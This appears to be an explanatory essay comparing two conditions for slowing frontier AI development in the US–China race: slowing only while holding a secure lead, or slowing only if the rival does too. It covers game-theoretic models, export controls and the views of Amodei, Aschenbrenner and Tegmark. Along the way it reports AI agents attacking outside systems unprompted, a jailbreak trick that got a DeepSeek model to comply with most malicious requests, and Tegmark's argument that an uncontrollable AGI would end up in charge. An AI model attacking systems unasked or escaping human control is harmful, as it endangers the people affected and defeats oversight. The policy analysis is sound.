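# Slowing Down Only When Ahead: Restraint Tied to a Technological Lead Versus Restraint Tied to a Rival's Matching

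## What are the two conditions for restraint, and how do they differ?

In a technology race between states, restraint means that a state deliberately develops or deploys a technology more slowly, or in smaller amounts, than it could. A state willing to slow down can set one of two conditions. Under the matching condition, it slows down if its rival does too. Under the lead condition, it slows down only while it holds a secure lead. Since 2024, this choice has become a practical matter in the contest between the United States and China over frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time.

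Much of the pressure for restraint comes from the people who build these models. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Pacing means slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up, without halting it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing should start at once, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

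Whether a country can take that year depends partly on its lead, the number of months its rival, working at its normal pace, would need to reach the same capability. A lead is secure when it is large enough that the country could slow down without being overtaken. Amodei described the lead condition with round numbers in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps use six months of that to make sure its own systems were safe. It would spend those six months of its lead, giving them up for safety work, and keep the other eighteen as its reserve, the part it refuses to spend.

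Anthropic gave an example of the matching condition in June 2026. It said a worldwide slowdown would likely be good, but warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read the proposal as a conditional pause in which laboratories in several countries stop together under verification, and both the United States and China have to take part.

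*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) also treats the two conditions as separate strategies. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and would allow about ten years for safety work. Plan B relies on the US government securing a lead of one to three years, and Plan C relies on a single company's lead, which might be two to nine months.

Other writers use different terms for similar ideas, and some use "restraint" to mean something different. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates individual restraint from collective restraint, and calls using up a lead "burning" it. Carlsmith also includes unconditional restraint, "dropping out of the race", where an actor slows down knowing that it will fall behind. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the term for a United States that already has overwhelmingly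 powerful AI and does not use it to threaten another country's survival. A government could promise this kind of restraint while developing AI at full speed.

### Why a state that fears the technology may not slow down alone

If the United States paused and China did not, most of the danger would remain because Chinese systems would still pose the risks that the pause was meant to reduce, and the United States would lose ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any laboratory or country that slows alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

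The economist Li Gan has worked the dilemma out with illustrative numbers. In the baseline that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets up, each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4, and the two split control evenly unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. These assumptions give four payoffs:

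- If both pause, each country gets 2.5.
- If both advance, each gets 1.0.
- If one advances while the other waits, the advancing country gets 3.2 and the waiting country 0.6.

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a joint race. But each does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6), so both advance if they have no way to check on each other.

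Carlsmith doubts that AI has to work like this. Suppose a government puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the government has good reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a better position if humanity survives may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to cooperate if the other does, so the obstacle is a lack of confidence that the other will cooperate, rather than a temptation to exploit its restraint.

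The two models are closer than they look, because changing one number in Gan's model turns its prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone rises from 20 to 35 percent and everything else stays the same, advancing alone is worth 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from pausing together. Much therefore depends on how dangerous each government believes its own program is, and Carlsmith concedes that a government that does not believe in the danger may race anyway and see no point in a joint slowdown.

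In either game, a state does worst if it waits while an equal rival advances. It can avoid this by getting the rival to slow down too, or by being far enough ahead to safely wait for a while.

### Where the two rules agree and disagree

State A has a single rival. A either holds a secure lead or is behind, and the rival either slows down or keeps racing.

| Position of A | Conduct of the rival | A under the matching condition | A under the lead condition |
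|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Slows down | Slows down | Slows down |
| Ahead | Keeps racing | **Races** | **Slows down, until only its reserve is left** |
| Behind | Slows down | **Slows down** | **Races** |
| Behind | Keeps racing | Races | Races |

A lead too narrow to be secure counts here as being behind. The lead condition is also read as generously as possible, as a commitment to show restraint whenever the lead is secure. Taken literally, "only while I hold a secure lead" makes a secure lead necessary for restraint but does not oblige anyone who has one to show restraint.

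The two rules first differ when A is ahead of a rival that keeps racing. Under the matching condition, the United States would not slow down until China did, however far ahead it was. Under the lead condition, it would use some of its lead for safety work whether or not China cooperated. This is the lead condition's main attraction, because China may well not cooperate. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) cited figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 points in March 2026, when the top American model was 2.7 percent ahead. A country catching up at that rate has little obvious reason to stop. The same figures are also a problem for the lead condition, since the United States can't slow down much with so small a lead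 before losing it.

The two conditions also lead to different actions when A is behind a rival that slows down. If A is China and the United States has paused to work on safety, China pauses too under the matching condition. Under the lead condition, it keeps going, uses the American pause to catch up, and ends up ahead. American writers seldom discuss the lead condition from the position of the country that is behind, because they usually assume the United States is ahead.

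Two countries that both follow the lead condition will never slow down at the same time, because at most one of them can be ahead and the other will race. Under the matching condition, they can slow down together, but they can also keep racing while each waits for the other to start. To slow down together, they need an agreement or a first move that the other side trusts.

Matching does not treat the two sides equally either. If both countries halt capability research at the same time, the one that is behind stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If they are right, "we slow if you slow" is not enough to offer the country that is behind, and the terms must also address the gap between the two.

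### What each rule requires a state to know

The matching condition depends on the rival's conduct, so A must be able to see what the rival is doing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrates how much this involves in its own Plan A, which shares only its name and general approach with Greenblatt's. The United States and China would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training runs would take place only in audited clusters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds auditors in the chip factories and monitoring devices inside the data centers, which would take one or two years to get ready. The aim is for each country to be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips are at sites open to audit.

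Under such a deal, each government judges the other's compliance from evidence that both have agreed to provide. Restraint ends on an agreed date, or when one side finds the other advancing in secret. In Gan's example, the threat to resume is believable because a country that discovers a breach in time gets a payoff of 1.0 from restarting and only 0.6 from continuing to wait. Real proposals are often vaguer. Anthropic acknowledged in its June report that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but a commentator at the National University of Singapore objected that the company had specified none of the three.

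A state that follows the lead condition has to estimate its lead, but it needs no agreement with anyone and no inspectors in its rival's data centers. The estimate depends on what the state measures. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead at a few months in AI research but several years in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, by how much and for how long, and points out that one country might have the best model while the other has put AI into more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Even with a single measure of capability, there can be more than one way to count the lead in months. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops completely, because part of the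 follower's progress came from copying the leader.

The leader alone makes this estimate and decides whether its lead is secure. Its restraint ends when the lead has shrunk to the reserve, or when new intelligence suggests that the rival was closer than the leader had thought. The rival has no say in either judgment and may not learn of it until the leader has sped up again. One government can therefore adopt the lead condition quickly, on its own authority, but it is hard for anyone else to hold that government to it.

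### A lead as a means and a lead as an end

Anyone who intends to slow down when ahead must first get or stay ahead. Supporters of the lead condition therefore tend to favor export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to a rival. People who want the lead for its own sake and have no plan to slow down also tend to favor them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States had to stay ahead both because authoritarian governments would use powerful AI badly and because nothing would stop evenly matched rivals from racing. He said export controls would provide a larger buffer for caution. In May 2026 Anthropic stressed the first reason, arguing that democracies must lead in AI so that they, and not authoritarian governments, shape its rules and norms.

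American politicians mostly speak of the lead as an end in itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes an example of bipartisan race talk from a Senate hearing in May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that in September 2026, after Amodei's essay appeared, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because he said the country would lose its competitive edge over China. Qi also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI laboratories held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead.

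The two aims differ in what a country does with its lead once it has one. Someone who wants the lead as a means should be able to say how large it must be before slowing down begins and how much of it to give up, as Amodei did with six months of a two-year lead. If the lead is an end in itself, every month given up is a loss, so no lead is large enough to justify slowing down.

Amodei's later position is harder to classify. In the September essay, he argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, which is almost word for word the lead condition. But he also promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Both can be true only if China slows down too, or if the United States can slow down and still advance as fast as China. Parrack thinks the second is possible because American laboratories have so much more computing power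 that they could match China's research speed using a fraction of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then offered to coordinate with China but refused to relax export controls, and ruled out a full pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Chinese officials drew no such distinctions, at least in public. The commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, complained that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Other Chinese experts told Qi that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse a moratorium share the aim of containing China. Both sets of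 comments come from the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, so they are better evidence of Beijing's preferred public position than of what its leaders privately believe. Still, a chip ban has the same effect on a Chinese laboratory whether it is meant to allow six months of caution or to secure permanent dominance.

The choice between the two conditions therefore depends heavily on how the rival reacts. A country that seeks a lead, even for the sake of caution, may make its rival race harder. The security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, would predict this. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a closing window. A rival may also doubt a leader's promise to slow down, because the leader may gain by breaking it once ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

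## How did the lead-based argument enter United States AI strategy?

In 2022 the United States government set out to get as far ahead of China as it could. The best-known argument for using such a lead to slow down came two years later, from people who had worked in AI laboratories. Officials had already made the lead their goal for military reasons, and most of their policy documents since then set out the same goal with no plan to give up any of the lead.

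### 2022: a lead with no upper limit

In a speech on September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. The country had long tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, an approach Sullivan called a "sliding scale" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies.

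Under the sliding scale, an official could decide that the lead was large enough and let a sale go through. Sullivan's new goal set no point at which the lead was large enough, so it left no part of the lead that could be given up for the sake of caution.

Sullivan described AI as one of several computing technologies that, along with biotechnology and clean energy, would multiply a country's strength. He was not talking about the dangers of AI itself. He also pointed to the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He took this as evidence that export controls could both keep a technology from a rival and harm the rival, weakening it on the battlefield over time.

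Three weeks later the Commerce Department acted on the new goal. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that it would restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The rules covered the chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Officials would normally refuse licenses to supply Chinese-owned factories that made logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometers or below, and Americans needed a license to help those factories make such chips. On October 13, bureau officials told a public briefing that the rules reflected Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

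The officials gave military and human rights reasons. They said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons and watch its own citizens. A government might do all of these things with AI that works as intended. A slower American program would not help prevent them, so these officials had no reason to consider one.

Sullivan did believe in a kind of restraint. On The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast, he later summed up the policy of Biden's last two years as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition". He meant using constant diplomacy to keep the contest from turning into a conflict, not slowing development.

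### 2024: a lead as room for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the lead a second purpose in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, contains one of the clearest statements of the lead condition.

Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in months. At some point during this "intelligence explosion", developers might need to wait six months to make sure their systems were safe, or move much of their computing power from improving the systems to learning how to control them. A country with a two-month lead would have no time for either, and would almost certainly race ahead for fear of being overtaken. A country with a two-year lead could give up part of it to do this safety work. Amodei gave ChinaTalk similar figures some months later.

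Aschenbrenner considered and rejected the matching condition. He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. He thought an AI treaty would be unstable because a secret crash program could give a country that cheated an overwhelming advantage. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s did not have this problem because it left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have gained little. It would have had the problem if both sides had cut their arsenals to almost nothing, or if weapons technology had been changing fast.

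The United States would therefore negotiate from strength, building up an advantage first and seeking an agreement afterwards. Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, it would offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

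This plan is harder to believe because Aschenbrenner also argued in the essay that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He wrote that such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that even a few months might be decisive. If so, a president will find it very hard to give up six months. The plan has no rule that would require it, and depends on whoever is in charge seeing the danger and choosing to wait.

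Aschenbrenner also doubted that the lead would last, because he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms or even a finished model. His most urgent recommendation was to lock down the laboratories, since theft could erase the lead that would give the United States time for caution.

### The entente strategy

In October 2024, Amodei proposed a different use for a lead. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI and then sets terms for everyone else. Amodei credited the strategy to a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

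In Amodei's plan, the coalition would begin by securing its own supply of chips, "scaling quickly", and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. As the carrot, it would offer a share of the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain and no longer competing. Amodei wrote that, if everything went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held at the end of the Cold War.

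Under this plan, only the countries that have lost hold back. The coalition itself speeds up, and in this passage Amodei does not mention using the advantage to develop AI more slowly. He wanted the lead so that democracies could avoid being overpowered and prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries. He thought even a temporary lead would help, because democracies might be able to make it last. Aschenbrenner's leader needs a lead long enough to lose some of it and still be ahead, while Amodei's coalition could start with a short lead and build on it.

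Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more than ever. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get the chips, he argued, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses of AI. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and their temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI. He said the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance.

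*On DeepSeek* leaves out the buffer for caution that Amodei described to ChinaTalk in early 2025. A politician who cared only about beating China could accept the essay's case for the export controls without agreeing to any later slowdown.

### What Washington kept

Biden came closest to joining the two aims on October 24, 2024, when he issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its first objective was for the United States to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Biden told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models, before and after release, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems acting on their own. He also wrote that the country should measure its success by its leadership on international norms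 as well as by the superiority of its technology.

In the memorandum, Biden described testing as essential to "preserving United States AI leadership". He presented caution and speed as supporting each other, rather than treating safety as something the lead would make possible. He also warned that the government had to act with "responsible speed" or risk losing ground to its competitors. The objectives don't specify how large a lead would allow the country to slow down, or what to do if safety and speed conflicted. A bad test result might still have delayed a model, but the tests were voluntary, and the company would have decided.

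A month later, the most prominent advice to Congress no longer included the pairing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel Congress created to study the relationship with China, made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every mental task. The commission wanted AI and data center companies to get long-term government contracts and priority access to supplies. Its recommendation had no provision for slowing down.

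In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the chip controls to most of the world through a regulation known as the diffusion rule. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China remained shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. It would have done more than any earlier measure to keep frontier AI in American and allied hands. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule, saying it was too complicated and would hold back American innovation.

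Trump had already revoked the 2023 executive order on AI safety under which Biden had written the October memorandum when he signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025. The new order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It listed human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the purposes of this dominance, but not time for safety work.

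Vice President JD Vance was blunter at an international AI summit in Paris that February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Aschenbrenner had wanted the lead so that the United States would have room to worry about safety, but Vance presented that worry as a way to lose the lead.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the space race. It also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and better ways to locate exported chips. None of these safety measures required laboratories to slow down, and the plan did not propose giving up any of the lead for more safety.

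In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it falsely suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Anthropic expected a continuing contest for advantage. If that is right, a government that puts off caution until it has won will never get to it.

### Selling chips to China

The Trump administration kept the goal of dominance but began to loosen the controls that protected the lead. The controls had always had gaps. Amodei recounted that the first rules let Nvidia keep selling China the H800, a version of its best chip, until the government banned it in October 2023. Nvidia could still sell the H20, which was less efficient for training models but good at running them, and Amodei wanted the government to ban that too.

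In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a license for them. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, with 25 percent going to the government. The Commerce Department wrote this into its rules in January 2026, replacing the presumption that it would refuse such sales with a case-by-case review.

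Supporters of the sales argued that selling would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On this view, a country leads when the rest of the world uses its products, and a few months' difference between the best models matters less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei objected that this way of thinking was a habit from the internet and telecommunications industries, where governments treat technology as a tool of trade policy. He thought AI would change the balance of power as much as nuclear weapons had, and possibly more. He wrote that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

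Selling better chips to China reduces the number of months by which the United States leads in AI. In return, the United States gets revenue and market share, but no extra time to make its own systems safe. Neither Sullivan's goal nor Aschenbrenner's would justify these sales.

By mid-2026 the remaining export controls kept most of the best chips and chipmaking equipment from China, but Chinese companies had found ways around them. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Anthropic pointed out that this was possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Amodei backed two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step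 toward tighter controls.

### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it argued the United States and its allies could "lock in" by 2028 if they acted quickly.

Anthropic based this on the gap in computing power, citing an analysis that put Huawei's output of AI computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It argued that Chinese laboratories had stayed close despite this gap by getting around the chip controls and by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to copy American models cheaply. It therefore wanted the government to close loopholes in the chip rules, help laboratories detect and punish distillation, and promote American AI abroad. A House committee had already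 unanimously approved a bill against distillation.

In the paper's good scenario, the American lead in 2028 is 12 to 24 months and growing. That year, models appear in the United States that are as far ahead of their predecessors as Anthropic's own Mythos Preview was in April 2026, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese companies win customers around the world with cheap systems that are good enough, and Chinese military hackers use AI to get further into critical infrastructure.

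In this argument, safety is mainly a reason to avoid a close race. Anthropic expected that in such a race, companies would release models faster and with fewer precautions, and governments would delay regulation for fear of falling behind. It also argued that Chinese laboratories were less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of the previous year. In an American government test that used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

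These are good reasons to think a close race is dangerous, but a wide lead would remove only one source of pressure to hurry. American companies would still be competing with each other, for example. A lead also would not make anyone slow down, and the paper contains no pledge that Anthropic or the United States would use any of the 12 to 24 months to go more slowly. In the good scenario, the lead gives democracies "critical breathing room", but they use it to set the rules and norms for AI, and the lead keeps growing. A country that slowed down for safety would see its lead shrink, at least for a while.

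Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thought the prospects were best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". That position is close to Aschenbrenner's plan to offer a deal once the United States had clearly won, although Anthropic did not want to wait that long to start talking. The company gave little evidence that a lead would help. It said a lead would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China, but did not explain why a government that had just lost access to chips would be more willing to listen.

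Amodei's version of the coalition changed somewhat that year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, members still share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, but they must also coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks and reject AI-powered repression. Amodei wanted to start with democracies and then admit any country that met the standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. The terms of membership did not include an agreement to build AI more slowly.

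### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on AI safety, attacked the entente strategy the month Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that the race to AGI would be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one reaches the end. On this view, a lead would not bring a country power, because nobody could control the machine and it would end up in charge whichever country built it.

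The argument depends on the claim that people will learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. Tegmark gave reasons to expect this. Companies mostly train their models not to say harmful things, which may not change any goals the models have. The first AGI will probably combine language models with memory, software tools and other components, and researchers have hardly begun to study how to control such combinations. AI companies also spend far less on control than on capability. Tegmark thought the entente strategy would make this worse because it "virtually guarantees" that China will race too and that both sides will cut corners.

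Aschenbrenner's plan partly addresses this, since his two-year lead is meant to leave time to solve the control problem. But Tegmark was willing to wait a couple more decades for AGI if necessary. If solving the control problem takes close to that long, a country that uses six months or even two years of its lead to slow down will still build AGI before it can control it.

Tegmark instead proposed pushing ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, and holding AGI back until its makers could show that it was safe. Governments already require such evidence for other technologies. Tegmark gave the example of a jet engine, which must have a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. He expected the United States and China to adopt such standards separately and out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and then to press other countries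 to follow.

Under this approach, each government would stop its own companies from building AGI because it did not want an uncontrollable machine on its own territory, so neither would need a lead or a matching promise from the other. This would work only if both governments shared Tegmark's view of the danger. If Beijing believed that it could control AGI and Washington did not, the American standard would slow down only the United States.

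Defenders of the entente strategy mostly accept that people could lose control of AI. They think this less likely than Tegmark does, and they fear AI-powered authoritarianism at least as much. Amodei says it "seems too terrible to contemplate". One reader who replied to Tegmark's essay thought the dispute depended entirely on which danger was greater. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it.

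The second figure is a stranger's guess, but the difference between the estimates explains why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. If the chance of losing control is 25 percent, there is a 75 percent chance that somebody will control the most powerful technology in the world, and it matters a great deal who. If the chance of losing control is close to 100 percent, as Tegmark believes, it hardly matters who gets there first. The answer also works better for some versions of the strategy than for others. Someone who plans to use the lead to reduce the risk can reply to Tegmark that winning and safety go together, but anyone who wants the lead without such a plan is relying on the risk already being low.

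By 2026 Amodei and Tegmark had come closer on regulation. Amodei wanted independent testers to examine every model above a certain size for four dangers, including loss of control, and wanted the government to be able to block a release. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which Tegmark also used as an example. But Amodei's proposal covered only the release of a model, while Tegmark also wanted standards for building one, because an AI that nobody can control may be dangerous before its release. Amodei wrote that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. By September he was also calling for slower development.

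## How much time for safety does a lead buy?

How long a leader can wait depends on its lead, L, and its reserve, R, both in months, and on the follower's pace, g. The pace is how many months of progress the follower makes in each month that the leader stands still. It is 1 if the follower carries on as usual, higher if it speeds up and lower if it slows down. The longest delay the leader can afford, in months, is:

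(L − R) / g

A leader that is nine months ahead and wants to stay six months ahead can give up three months of its lead. The table shows how long it takes to use up those three months at different values of g, and does the same for the example Amodei gave ChinaTalk.

| Follower's pace while the leader stands still (g) | Nine months ahead, six kept | Two years ahead, eighteen months kept |
|---|---|---|
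| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 2 months | 4 months |

Amodei's figure of six months assumes that China neither speeds up nor slows down while the United States waits. He meant it as an illustration and did not explain why the reserve should be eighteen months. The size of the reserve matters because a country nine months ahead could not slow down at all if it wanted to keep eighteen months in reserve.

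A leader can slow down instead of stopping. If it works at half speed while the follower keeps its normal pace, the lead shrinks by half a month each month, so three months of lead last for six. The total delay is still three months, because the leader does three months' work in that time. Whether it slows or stops, the leader can use each month of lead only once, so a laboratory that stops for three months after one alarming test result will have only its reserve left when the next one arrives.

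### What changes the lead and the follower's pace

Theft can reduce the lead overnight and also make the follower faster. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, follows an American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Early in the story, OpenBrain has a model good enough at AI research that stealing it could speed up Chinese research by almost 50 percent, close to the 1.5 in the table. China waits and steals a better model in February 2027. DeepCent goes from about six months behind in mid-2026 to two months behind in August 2027.

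Ideas are harder to protect than models. In the scenario, many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and one spy keeps sending them to Beijing after the company has secured its models. Published research spreads even more easily, and in both directions, since American laboratories now use techniques that Chinese ones developed. A leader that wants to protect its lead has a reason to publish less about capabilities, but that reason doesn't extend to safety research. Amodei told ChinaTalk he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods for making models more reliable.

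The follower's supply of chips affects how fast it can advance on its own. Amodei said that a laboratory with enough chips can make "model after model", whereas stealing a model gets a rival only one. He expected smugglers to get tens of thousands of chips past the export controls, but not a million, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He preferred the controls to having America speed up. A country that stays ahead by speeding up has less time to be careful than one that holds its rival back. He thought Chinese chipmakers might catch up in 10 to 15 years, long after the period that worried him, which he expected to end by 2030.

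When AI does AI research, it is harder to say what a month of lead is worth. In August 2027 in the scenario, AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by 25 at OpenBrain and by 10 at DeepCent. DeepCent is two months behind, and at its speed those two months equal about twenty months of research at the old human pace. If OpenBrain stopped and DeepCent's multiplier rose from 10 to 25, g would be roughly 2.5, and OpenBrain's two-month lead would give it less than four weeks for safety, even with no reserve.

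### Would China slow down if the United States did?

Distillation, in which a laboratory trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, speeds up a follower while the leader is advancing, but it may help the leader during a pause. If American companies stop releasing better models, the follower has less to copy and g falls below 1 (it is 0.5 in Gan's model).

Some people concluded in 2026 that the United States could slow both its own AI progress and China's by acting alone. *America First*, an essay written after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, points to a tension between two common American beliefs: that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, and that Chinese companies make progress largely by copying American models. If Chinese companies depend that heavily on American models, they may be able to keep up but unable to take the lead.

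Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the 2027 scenario, drew a similar conclusion in a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress too.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario, for what a company could do in this situation. It describes a case in which leaked models and algorithms drive most Chinese progress. An early American slowdown would then be "basically free". American companies could move only as fast as China would have moved anyway. This approach, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "China match", would give the companies more time to prepare for dangerous systems.

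The evidence for this dependence is thin so far. *America First* relies mostly on posts on X and describes its argument as speculation. It suggests measuring how much of each new non-American model comes from the public capabilities of American ones. Amodei has suggested statistically comparing two models' outputs, since a distilled model often picks up the original's mannerisms. Such a test could show copying, but not how much progress the copier would have made without it.

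Researchers would learn more if American companies held back their best models for six months, or shut down the accounts that rivals use for distillation. Slower Chinese progress soon afterwards would support the argument, while a gap that kept closing at the usual rate would count against it. Researchers could also train two copies of the same open model, only one of them on the outputs of American models, and measure the difference.

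Even strong evidence of dependence would leave some problems unsolved. *America First* suggests that companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress much. This would deprive distillers of new material and protect the American lead, but the companies would still be building more powerful systems. In the 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses its most dangerous system only internally.

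Slowing down without losing the lead also depends on the leaks that keep the lead small. If American laboratories stopped the leaks, China would fall further behind, but its remaining progress would not rely on American work, so an American pause would do little to slow it. China's dependence may not last either, because a country whose own AI can do AI research has less need to copy. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so measurements made in 2026 could be out of date by the time the United States most wants to use its lead to slow down.

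### Ordinary safety rules cost very little

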